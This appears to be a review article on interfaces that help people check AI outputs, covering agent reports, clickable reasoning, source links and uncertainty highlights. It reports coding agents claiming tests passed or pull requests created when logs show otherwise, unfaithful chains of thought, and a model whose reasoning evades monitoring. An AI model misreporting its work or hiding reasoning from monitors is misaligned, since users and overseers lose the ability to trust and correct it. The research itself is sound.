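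Many participants in the third Magentic-UI study also did the task themselves, and the researchers suspect that this evened out the results of the two interfaces. If so, the study may underestimate how much a good display matters when the user cannot redo the work. It may also overestimate how many errors people would catch in everyday use, because the participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, and several said they would put in less effort outside the study.

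These experiments also relied on questions with one accepted answer, but people using agents for themselves often change their minds about what they want. One participant in the first study noticed the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided five were enough. It is hard to say whether this participant missed an error. Studies with 8 to 14 people are also too small to show how such choices affect the results.

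### When the agent summarises its own work

The most zoomed-out view of a run is often the agent's own final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with logs of what coding agents had done. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions, and the median report contained only four claims.

They then gave a language model each report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Scored against the logs, the lists had an average F1 of 0.20 out of 1. F1 combines how much of a list is correct with how much of the log it covers. Much of this loss is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. But reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions when developers later changed or removed the agent's code than when they did not. A user therefore can't use how much a report leaves out to judge whether the work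 needs correcting.

The finding that reports drift towards the plan comes from comparing the report R with the plan P and the log L:

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS means the same as in their measure of divergence. Suppose the earlier agent, which planned to read, edit and test but ran the tests before editing, writes a report that follows the planned order. The report matches the plan completely but shares only two of its three actions with the log in the right order, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

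The median score was zero, and 39% of sessions had a positive score. The correlation between this score and divergence was 0.55. Part of this trend follows from the definition, because if an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than the log. But the score was usually positive where the plan and the log differed most, although the formula does not force it to be positive when they differ.

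The individual examples are easier to interpret. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed that it had only searched for text in the test files. Another claimed to have created a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into a project, when it had only read files and looked up information.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify. A person checked 99 of these judgements and accepted only 36 of the claims, while the model had accepted 66. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall rate of unsupported claims. Interfaces like the specification view could have the same problem, because they would need some automatic judge to award the ticks. All of these results come from coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used a single tool, Claude Code.

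Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. For example, "All tests pass" would link to the test run. If the agent never ran the tests, the interface could mark the claim as unverified, so the user would know what to check first.

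## Making a model's reasoning steps clickable

An agent's trace often contains passages that are only chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. Chatbots write it too, and it can be very long. The 13 examples used in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 156 sentences. Several of the nine experienced users surveyed for the paper complained that such reasoning was repetitive and that they lost track of which conclusion rested on which premise once the model began correcting itself.

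To make this text clickable, a program has to divide it into addressable units and record how they relate to each other.

### From a word problem to a graph

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a model's reasoning steps clickable for school mathematics problems in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. One of their problems is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long.

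A language model receives the problem with a worked solution and tags the parts. The facts are 10 tiles, 20 tiles and 6 inches per tile. Other tags mark each step, its formula, its calculation and the variable it produces. With a mistake in step 4, the tagged solution might look like this:

| Step | Formula | Calculation | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the width in inches | tiles × tile size | 10 × 6 = 60 | width: 60 in |
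| 2. Convert it to feet | inches ÷ 12 | 60 ÷ 12 = 5 | width: 5 ft |
| 3. Find the length in inches | tiles × tile size | 20 × 6 = 120 | length: 120 in |
| 4. Convert it to feet | inches ÷ 10 | 120 ÷ 10 = 12 | length: 12 ft |
| 5. Find the area | width × length | 5 × 12 = 60 | area: 60 sq ft |

The right answer is 50 square feet, because 120 inches is 10 feet. A separate tag records that step 4 is wrong, so the researchers can score people's answers.

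A language model then combines the tags with a fixed web-page template to produce one of three interactive formats:

- **Highlighted text** shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
- **Pseudo-code** turns each step into a line that sets or updates a variable. Playback controls run through the lines as a debugger would, and a panel shows the current values.
- **A graph** draws each value as a node and each operation as a connecting line, running from left to right.

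All three show the question on the left with a short summary of its key numbers. Each variable keeps the same colour everywhere, which ties the numbers in the solution to the facts in the question.

In the graph of the bathroom problem, the tile counts and the tile size lead to nodes for 60 inches and 120 inches. A line labeled "÷ 12" runs from the first to 5 feet, and a line labeled "÷ 10" runs from the second to 12 feet. The two conversions should both divide by 12, and a graph can show them side by side, so the mistake is easier to notice than in a paragraph with another step between them. The graph would help less if the solution had started with 12 tiles instead of 10, because every later operation would be correct and the user would have to compare the first node with the question.

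### Results for the four formats

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose answer times suggested guessing or distraction. The other 125 each checked ten solutions in a single format, either plain text or one of the three interactive versions. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect and typed in the faulty step if they thought there was one. The problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, and the solutions had four to seven steps. The faulty ones contained planted errors of nine types, including miscounting, a wrong unit conversion, a missing step and an invented fact.

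| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, though highlighted text only barely reached significance (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The graph had the strongest result, with p = 0.003 for judging solutions. The differences in accuracy among the interactive formats could be due to chance, as could all the differences in time. The formats did not differ significantly on any single type of error.

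The paper gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12, for judging solutions, identifying steps and time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of the three results are probably copying errors. The paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

The study also doesn't show that clicking helped. The interactive versions added a summary, colours and a layout that keeps the question in view, all of which a static page could have. The pseudo-code version did not reveal the solution one step at a time, but its users were about as accurate as those with highlighted text, which did. This weakly suggests that stepping through the solution was not essential. A study would need to give every group the same information and visual aids to test whether clicking itself helps.

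### A reviewer who suspects everything

Only one of the ten solutions each person saw was correct. Zhou and colleagues call their main figure an error-detection rate in the paper's abstract, but it is accuracy over all ten solutions, including the correct one. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

Accuracy = (9d + 1 − f) / 10

The table applies this to three imaginary reviewers, and also shows how they would score if half the solutions were correct.

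| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, 9 of 10 faulty | Accuracy, 5 of 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 0% | 82% | 90% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 85% | 65% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The careful reviewer is easily the best of the three but scores lowest on a test like this one. Someone who pressed "incorrect" ten times without reading anything would have scored 90%, higher than the average of any of the four groups.

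Applied to the real results, the formula implies that the graph group, with an accuracy of 85.6%, detected between 84% of errors (if nobody raised a false alarm) and 95% (if everybody rejected the correct solution). For plain text, the range is 71% to 82%. So the graph group caught more errors whatever the false-alarm rates were. But it may have done so partly by being readier to reject any solution, and because each person saw only one correct solution, there are only about 31 judgements per group to check this with.

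People's ability to locate the error is better evidence. The graph group identified the faulty step 85% of the time and the plain-text group 66%. Someone who rejected every solution and guessed the step would be right between 14% and 25% of the time, depending on the number of steps. A greater tendency to reject solutions can't by itself explain the gap between the groups, so the graph version probably did help people follow the reasoning.

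Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test covering all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire people. They could instead have given each person five correct and five faulty solutions and varied the error types between people.

### A test with as many right answers as wrong ones

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used a balanced set of problems from the same collection. In its interface, the model itself writes the tags as it reasons, marking goals, premises and partial results and referring to the earlier steps that each one uses. Clicking a segment highlights everything it depends on. Llama 3.3, the model in the user study, was about as accurate with the tags (95.9% of problems solved) as without them (95.3%). But its answers became about three times as long, because each step had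 to make sense on its own.

Eighty people recruited online each checked four answers, two right and two wrong. They rated the interactive version as easier to use than plain text (6.09 versus 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 versus 5.43), and both differences were statistically significant. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they judged 62% of the answers correctly with the interactive version and 68% with plain text, a difference that could be due to chance.

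The published figures also imply that the interactive group caught between 24% and 35% of the wrong answers, and the plain-text group between 36% and 56%. The lower limits come from each group's accuracy. When half the answers are wrong, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the accuracy minus one, which is 24 percentage points for the interactive version and 36 for plain text. The detection rate can't be lower than this difference. The upper limits are the shares of people who recognised any mistake at all, which were 13 of 37 with the interactive version and 24 of 43 with plain text.

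People preferred the interactive version but caught no more errors with it, and possibly fewer. Schröppel suggests that the length of the explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of their structure. Schröppel also used wrong answers that Llama 3.3 had produced itself, whereas Zhou and colleagues used planted mistakes. A model that solves 96% of such problems probably fails on the tricky ones, where a wrong answer can look sensible.

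That success rate also makes false alarms a problem in ordinary use. Out of 100 answers from this model, about 96 would be right. The suspicious reviewer in the table would reject about 61, and fewer than four of those would be wrong.

### Marking suspicious steps automatically

With a hundred steps or more, users also need help deciding where to look. ReasonDiag, the system that Chen and colleagues built, tries to find the faulty steps for them:

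1. It splits the reasoning into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a claim that can be checked.
2. The language model identifies the earlier sentences that each claim rests on.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about the claims.
4. A logic solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

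The interface displays the steps as circles along a line. Faulty steps are red, and red arcs connect them to the later steps they affect. Clicking a red step shows the evidence against it or the premises it should have followed from. One participant, a mathematics student, started from the final answer in a chain of 97 steps and followed the red path back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands but had not lowered that digit.

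Another participant looked at the question about the 1977 Yankees that AGDebugger's users had also struggled with. The model had first given some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated them as established facts, although the model had checked nothing in between.

Averaged across the 13 test examples, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it marked were faulty. When simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found 66% of the faulty steps, and 43% of its marks were right. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a user can dismiss a wrong mark more quickly than she can search the whole text for a missed error. This choice is reasonable if users check the marks. In two of the examples, however, fewer than one mark in ten was right, because the system misjudged an early step and then marked many of the steps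 that relied on it.

Sixteen people tried the system and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether they would have found fewer errors by reading the text. Several noted that the system marks errors but doesn't fix them, and wanted to correct the reasoning themselves.

### Editing the reasoning

Schröppel's interface lets users comment on a faulty step. The system then keeps the steps before it, adds the comment and has the model write the rest again. Among people who had recognised a mistake, this process led to the right answer 36% of the time with the interactive version and 60% with plain text. The comparison included only 37 people, and the difference was not significant.

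*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns the chain of thought into a tree of topics that users can edit before they see the answer. In the prototype, Hippo, the tree grows one node at a time as the model reasons. Users can rewrite, add or delete nodes, or have the model regenerate them. When the reasoning reaches something users may know better, such as their budget for a trip, Hippo pauses and prompts them for it. The model then writes the answer from the edited reasoning. Hovering over a sentence in the answer highlights the related nodes.

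Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and a plain version for another. The dilemmas were whether to step in when ageing parents can't manage their money and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The plain version showed the reasoning as ordinary text. Participants could edit the reasoning in both versions, which makes the comparison fairer than most because the ability to edit can't by itself explain a difference in results.

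On seven-point scales, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain version. They also gave higher ratings with Hippo for their awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 versus 4.69) and their confidence in their own decision (6.06 versus 5.06). Satisfaction with the answer did not differ significantly. These are all self-ratings, and the dilemmas had no right answers, so there was no way to check whether the extra confidence was justified.

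Participants rarely edited the tree unless it showed them a question. One said they knew they could edit the plain version but didn't know where to start. So the questions probably mattered more than the freedom to edit. One person told Hippo that the friend tended to gaslight people, and the answer included advice for that. But she could have typed the same sentence into an ordinary chat, so it is unclear how much the tree added beyond prompting her to think of it.

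Hippo could also ask users the wrong questions. When a neuroscientist asked how the brain consolidates memories, Hippo stopped for his input when the model wrote that it was "a bit fuzzy on the mechanisms". The model was uncertain there, but the neuroscientist didn't want to answer his own question.

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users correct a model's reasoning as they would edit a document with tracked changes. It aims to prevent a common problem in which the user points out an error and the model's reply acknowledges it, but the model then makes the same error again. When the model simply continued from the edited text, it tended to repeat its old ending. The system therefore shortens the part before the edit and masks its numbers, emphasises the edited part, and removes nearly everything after it. Another language model can then condense the result into a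 new prompt.

They report an improvement of over 25% in the success rate of corrections, with about 40% fewer tokens, compared with correcting the model through conversation. This helps once someone has found the error, but finding it was the hard part for the people in Schröppel's study. The system also changes text the user didn't edit, so she can't assume the model starts from exactly the reasoning she approved.

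### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. A chain of thought can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

For the bathroom problem, this hardly matters. If all five steps are valid, the answer is right, however the model arrived at it. It matters much more for choices that no calculation can settle. Suppose an agent recommends a hotel in Coimbra because it came first in the search results, but writes that it chose the hotel for its quiet street. The street may well be quiet, so the user could click on that reason, confirm it on a map and approve the booking without learning that the agent picked the hotel for its position in the list. If the user deleted the sentence about the street, the agent would still recommend the same hotel.

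Researchers have tested which steps an answer depends on by deleting some of them. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a score for separating steps that contribute to the answer from "decorative" ones. The researchers removed steps from a large model's solutions to mathematics problems, then prompted the model with the rest. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first, but the model kept most of its performance when they removed up to half of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring. A step the model can do without is not necessarily fake, since the other steps may imply it. But a user who edits such a step may see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the tool is broken.

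While testing models for Deep Interaction, Zhou and colleagues saw that some gave the right answer after incorrect steps, and others repeated an earlier answer even though the numbers in the question had changed. In such cases, users can learn little about where the answer came from by checking the steps.

People may also misread which steps influenced which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which 80 people each answered 50 questions. Each question highlighted four steps in a reasoning text and asked which one, if removed, would change a particular later step. The researchers had found the answer by removing the step and seeing what the model wrote instead. They avoided misleading options, but as the paper's title indicates, people still tended to misunderstand how the steps were connected.

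The links between steps in these interfaces have the same weakness. In Schröppel's system, the model writes the references between steps itself, and in ReasonDiag another language model decides which premises a step rests on. Hippo matches sentences in the answer to nodes with a similar meaning, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not indicate a causal link inside the model. A user who clicks a step to see what it depends on therefore sees an interpretation of the text. This may be enough to check an argument, but it is weak evidence about what the model did.

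Many users don't see the model's original reasoning. According to a March 2026 survey of providers by Chen and colleagues, the apps from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, while those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. In the first group, a clickable step would be a step in the summary, which could leave out the sentence that reveals a problem.

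Developers also read chains of thought to catch models misbehaving, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. OpenAI still monitors its models' reasoning but also calls for auditing methods that don't depend on it.

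One experimental approach lets people edit a description of the model's internal state instead of its reasoning text. In *VERS* (2026), one component describes the state in words and another converts an edited description into a change to the model's activations. The researchers tested this at points in 200 correct solutions where the model had continued without hesitating. When they edited the description to express doubt, keeping the edits deliberately weak, the next paragraph began with doubt 35.1% of the time, up from 8.8%. A random change of the same size had no such effect, so the meaning of the edit probably mattered.

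## Highlights that show sources or mark doubtful words

An interface can also add highlights to a finished answer without showing any of the model's reasoning. Some highlights are provenance links, which show the passage or data that supposedly supports a phrase when the user hovers over it or clicks it. Others mark words that the system rates as doubtful. Designers hope both kinds will help readers focus on the parts that contain errors.

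### How a phrase gets its link

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, which is designed for text that a language model writes from structured data, such as match statistics. The model writes a data field's name where its value should go, and an ordinary program fills in the value. This connects some generated words to their source about as reliably as brushing and linking connects points in different scatterplots.

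Suppose the data for a hotel in Coimbra list a room at 84 euros, breakfast at 12 and parking at 15. SymGen would produce a sentence about it like this:

1. The model receives the data, including the field names, and a request to describe the offer.
2. It writes `The quiet room costs {{ room.price }} euros, and breakfast is another {{ breakfast.price }}.`
3. The program replaces each field name with its value: "The quiet room costs 84 euros, and breakfast is another 12."
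4. The interface highlights the two numbers. When the user hovers over 12, she sees the breakfast price in the data.

Because the program copies each value from the field the model named, the link always leads to where the number came from. But the model can name the wrong field. If it named the parking price, the sentence would give the price of breakfast as 15 euros, and a user who hovered over the number could see why. If parking also cost 12 euros, the sentence would be true even though its link was wrong. The word "quiet" doesn't come from any field, so the model may have made it up. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around an accurate reference can still be false.

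The models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rarely named the wrong field. Three members of the team checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and judged over 99.5% of them correct. The team also tried adding links afterwards by searching the finished text for values from the data. This gave the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, presumably because the same numbers occur many times in a table of basketball statistics.

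Highlighted Chain of Thought, or *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), prompts a model to repeat the user's question with numbered tags around the key facts, then write its answer with the same tags around the phrases that use those facts. The prompt includes eight examples of this. The interface then turns the tags into matching colours. The method doesn't need structured data.

The model chooses the tags itself, and no separate program checks that a tagged phrase in the answer corresponds to the fact with the same number. The tags made the models 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on most groups of tasks, but this gain doesn't prove that the links are right. When the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, the models still scored 1.2 points higher on average than without tags.

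A system can also write the text first and look for the sources afterwards. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) does this for summaries of medical notes. GPT-4 summarises a note, splits the summary into small claims, and matches each claim to a passage in the note. Hovering over either a claim or its matching passage highlights the other. The reader can also hold down a key to highlight every part of the note that the summary covers, which leaves the omitted parts unmarked.

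Medical experts checked 159 of these links and found 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 were slightly off in meaning, such as one linking "sore throat and cough" to a condition that often but not always causes both. The remaining 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary itself contained an invented claim. Experts can correct the links, but checking a summary of about 150 words against a note of about 300 took 10 to 25 minutes.

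Of the three methods, only SymGen guarantees anything about its links, and it guarantees only that a value comes from the field the link shows. With the other two, a language model determines which sources support which claims. Kambhamettu and colleagues also point out that matching sources to a claim after the model has written it can't show what the model relied on when writing it.

### Whether links help people find errors

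All three teams tested their links on people, and all three found that the links saved time. Their results on faulty outputs differ widely.

| Links | People | Task | Time, with and without links | Success on faulty outputs, with and without links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymGen | 60 | Check a summary of a basketball game against a table | 20% less with links | About the same |
| HoT | 63 | Judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions | 47 s and 62 s | 55% and 72% |
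| Traceable Text | 20 | Answer questions about medical notes with faulty summaries | 1.8 min and 2.9 min | 70% and 12.5% |

The SymGen study recruited people online, paid them extra for correct answers, and had each of them check four summaries, two with links. To create faulty summaries, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most two. Hovering over the wrong number would therefore have shown that it came from the wrong field, but people with links were no more likely to find the error. They felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. The results support the researchers' conclusion that links make checking faster and more pleasant, but nothing beyond that. People without links could also find every number in the table, but it took them longer.

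In the HoT study, each student judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without. The wording was the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the colours well. Students with highlights accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% for those without. But the share of wrong answers they caught was 17 points lower.

The highlights may have made people less accurate overall, as well as readier to accept answers. If half the answers are right, as in the pool the researchers used, these rates give an overall accuracy of about 70% with highlights and 76% without. If the two groups were similar in size and the published spreads are standard deviations between participants, the 17-point drop in detecting wrong answers would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.01), but the rise in accepting right answers easily could (p is about 0.4).

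The scoring exaggerates the harm from highlights. Students had two minutes per question, and if they ran out of time, the researchers counted them as judging the answer incorrect. This would have raised the detection rate of the group without highlights, which was slower, but it would also have made that group reject more right answers. If time-outs were equally common for right and wrong answers and explained the whole gap between the groups in accepting right answers, they would account for only about 3 points of the 17-point gap in detection. They could account for more if wrong answers took longer to judge.

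Two of the mistakes that students missed suggest how highlights can mislead. In one, a passage described three field goals by the same player in the last quarter of a football game. The model highlighted the first two and answered "two". The highlights correctly showed where the answer came from, but the reader had to notice the third field goal, which wasn't highlighted. In the other, the model used the right numbers from the question but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Someone who checked only that the highlighted numbers matched would have missed the error.

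Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights can create a false sense of reliability, but they also estimate that highlights would improve people's accuracy in practice because models are usually right. They calculate it as:

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

M is the share of the model's answers that are right, H₁ is the share of right answers that people accept, and H₂ is the share of wrong answers that they reject. At the acceptance and rejection rates from the study, P is higher with highlights when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, P would be 83% with highlights and 78% without.

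This measure is flawed because someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 95%. People check a model's answers to catch the wrong ones, and of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, they would miss about 23 with highlights, compared with 14 without. The time saved may justify the extra errors for low-stakes questions, but probably not for a dose of medicine.

### Why links helped readers of medical notes

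The result for Traceable Text is much better, at least for summaries that contained errors. The participants, whose median age was 60, were mostly members of an advisory council for patients and families. Each answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, two with links and two without. They got 28 of 40 answers right with links and 5 of 40 without. They then did the same with four summaries that experts had checked, and got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

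Unlike in the other two tests, participants answered questions about a patient's care and did not judge whether a summary was correct, so these figures are not error-detection rates. As in the AgentGUI study, people could tell from the questions where to look. A reader asked about blood pressure, for example, can go to the claim about blood pressure and follow its link to the sentence that contradicts it.

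The links also pointed readers to information they could otherwise miss. A doctor's note is full of abbreviations and Latin, so a reader without medical training may not recognise the relevant line. Linking plain words to that line helps such a reader more than linking a number in a sentence to a number in a table. HoT's links lead back to the question, which the student has just read and which doesn't show whether the model calculated correctly.

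Participants answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% of the time without them, but were about equally confident in both cases. Those without links evidently didn't realise how often the summary had misled them.

Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look supported and that readers who rely on links may read less of the source. They did not design their study to measure either effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that links to sources could lower overreliance if people follow them, or increase it if people take their presence as a sign of quality. It cites an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which people rarely clicked on source links.

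More recent evidence favours showing people the source over a model's account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a study in which people checked AI-generated answers about documents that contained known errors. They used the whole document, passages found by a keyword search, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the whole document, without a loss of quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

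This fits the HoT result, since in both cases a language model decided what counted as support and people trusted its judgment. But a language model also chose the links in Traceable Text, where people did much better, possibly because those links led to text that the model had not written and that could contradict it. An interface that shows the original passage gives readers a chance to disagree with the model, even if the model chose the passage.

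### What a word's probability measures

Uncertainty marks usually come from a language model's token probabilities. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. The interface can then colour the tokens that had a low probability. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), for example, describes a tool for model auditors that colours tokens in five tiers, beginning with dark green for a probability of at least 0.8. Hovering over a token shows its exact probability and the alternative tokens.

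A word may consist of several tokens, so the interface has to combine their probabilities. A common method is to subtract the geometric mean of the probabilities from one. If a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is about 0.29. The middle token alone has an uncertainty of 0.5, which the average partly hides.

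*LLM-FACETS* presents such colours as a way to see when a model is "guessing", but a low probability shows only that the model could easily have written something else, which may have been just as good. If an agent starts a sentence with "The night in Coimbra is", it might continue with "a", "worth", "optional" or "included". Each of these words may have a low probability, even though all of them could lead to a true sentence. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) notes that methods like this also tend to overstate the uncertainty of punctuation and other tokens that carry little information.

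An interface can also leave a wrong word unmarked, which is more dangerous. In the earlier example of a faulty trace, the agent searched for a room on 14 June although the trip was in May. When it wrote its answer, it would likely have given "June" a very high probability because the date was in the search results, so the interface would not have marked the one wrong word.

### Marking the code that people would change

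Programmers might find it more useful to have the parts of the code they will need to change marked. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of mark on code that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had written for three short Python tasks. All three programs contained errors.

To predict the changes, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the code, six for each task. The researchers then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed, a total of 203 characters. For comparison, they highlighted tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.694, a total of 205 characters. This threshold was high enough to include many tokens with a probability above 0.5.

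The two sets of highlights hardly agreed. One task was to test whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex wrote a program with the right logic but with keywords that don't exist in Python, such as "end". The low-probability highlights didn't mark these keywords, but they did mark "def", the correct word for starting a function. In general, they often fell on the beginnings of blocks, comparison signs and new variable names, where the model had several reasonable choices. The highlights based on people's edits marked the invalid keywords and a section of unnecessary code.

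Thirty employees of a large technology company each did all three tasks, with a different kind of highlighting each time and a limit of 10 minutes per task.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens people tend to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

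Marking low-probability tokens had no clear benefit on any of these measures. One programmer said there were so many highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". People finished significantly faster with highlights based on edits than with low-probability highlights, but it was less certain that they were faster than people with no highlights (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret, since it cut off 70% of the attempts without highlights or with low-probability ones, and 44% of those with highlights based on edits.

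Vasconcelos and colleagues also checked whether the highlights changed what people edited. People changed 65% of the tokens marked by the edit-based method, but only 47% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% with highlighting and 23% without. So programmers followed highlights that pointed to a plausible mistake, rather than editing whatever was coloured.

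Following the highlights could also make people stop too early. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the edit-based highlights marked only an unnecessary zero. Deleting it made the program pass the automatic tests, but the program still failed in one special case. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted that version, about the same share as in the other groups, but they did so sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5 without highlights. With so few people, this is only weak evidence of overreliance.

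The study probably shows such highlights at their best, because the researchers had already collected corrections to the same code. In ordinary use, a system would have to predict edits to code nobody has corrected yet. The researchers suggest that it could learn to do this from records of what programmers change. All the code in the study was faulty, so it can't show whether highlights would make people distrust correct code.

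Even good highlights left people unsure what to do. One programmer did not know whether to delete a marked word, add something to it, or rewrite the line. Several wanted an explanation to appear when they hovered over a highlight.

### Confidence colours in medical answers

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found early support for colouring text by how likely it is to be true. Of several designs, people preferred the one that coloured every phrase. Those who had trusted a faulty answer trusted it less after seeing its errors marked. However, the researchers wrote both the answers and the scores by hand, so they controlled how accurate the marks were.

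With scores from an actual model, the effect can go the other way. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could also search the web and open links. They saw the answers in one of four forms:

- without any sign of uncertainty;
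- with a single bar for the uncertainty of the whole answer;
- as a graph of claims and arguments, each with its own percentage;
- with each word in a shade of red that became darker as its probability fell.

People who saw the coloured words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty. The bar and the graph each made people less confident in their own answers, but not more likely to agree with the AI. The graph also made them less likely to check anything on the web. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were so hard.

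Marking doubtful words made people agree more, possibly because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. Most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so a wrong answer can be almost entirely unmarked, with a little red on a harmless adjective. The researchers did not select answers for good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reproduce how overconfident models are in practice.

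The experiment doesn't show whether the amount of detail caused these differences, because the red shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the graph used percentages the model gave when asked how sure it was. People may have reacted to the source of the numbers or to how the numbers looked. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and old by 2026, so a better one might produce more useful scores.

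Stating uncertainty in words has sometimes worked better than marking it with colours. Villavicencio and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment, people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and that an impersonal remark about uncertainty had less effect. A hedge like this applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show the reader which words to check, but it also leaves no unmarked words that she might take as confirmed.

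## Clicking from an output into the computation behind it

Some interfaces display measurements of the model instead of text it writes. They might show which parts of the input affected an output, or which internal units were active while the model produced it. Many of these displays come from research on image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture.

### Heatmaps, concepts and prototypes

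Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a bird as a cardinal. There are three common ways to explain the label:

- A heatmap colours each pixel or region by how much it mattered. One way to compute this is to hide part of the photo and measure how far the classifier's confidence in "cardinal" falls.
- A concept explanation gives scores to named attributes, such as +2.7 for "wings".
- A prototype explanation shows regions that the model learned from its training photos, such as the crest of another cardinal, and how closely parts of the new photo resemble them.

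In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) sort common complaints about static explanations into three groups. People get too much information at once, since a concept explanation can draw on a list of over a thousand attributes. They struggle to connect pixels with meanings, because a heatmap may show a red patch without naming the body part it covers, and a concept explanation may list "wing" without showing where the wing is. They also can't explore further.

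The team designed an interaction for each complaint. With filtering, a slider hides everything below a chosen level of importance. With overlays, hovering over a heatmap or prototype puts a dot on the nearest body part and names it, while hovering over a concept marks its place in the photo. With editing, the user changes the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watches the label and explanation update.

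### What interaction added in a bird identification study

Panigrahi and colleagues recruited 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. Each person tried all 12 combinations of the three explanation types and four presentations: static, filtering, overlays and editing. They had about two minutes with each combination, then named the body parts that the explanation showed as most and least important.

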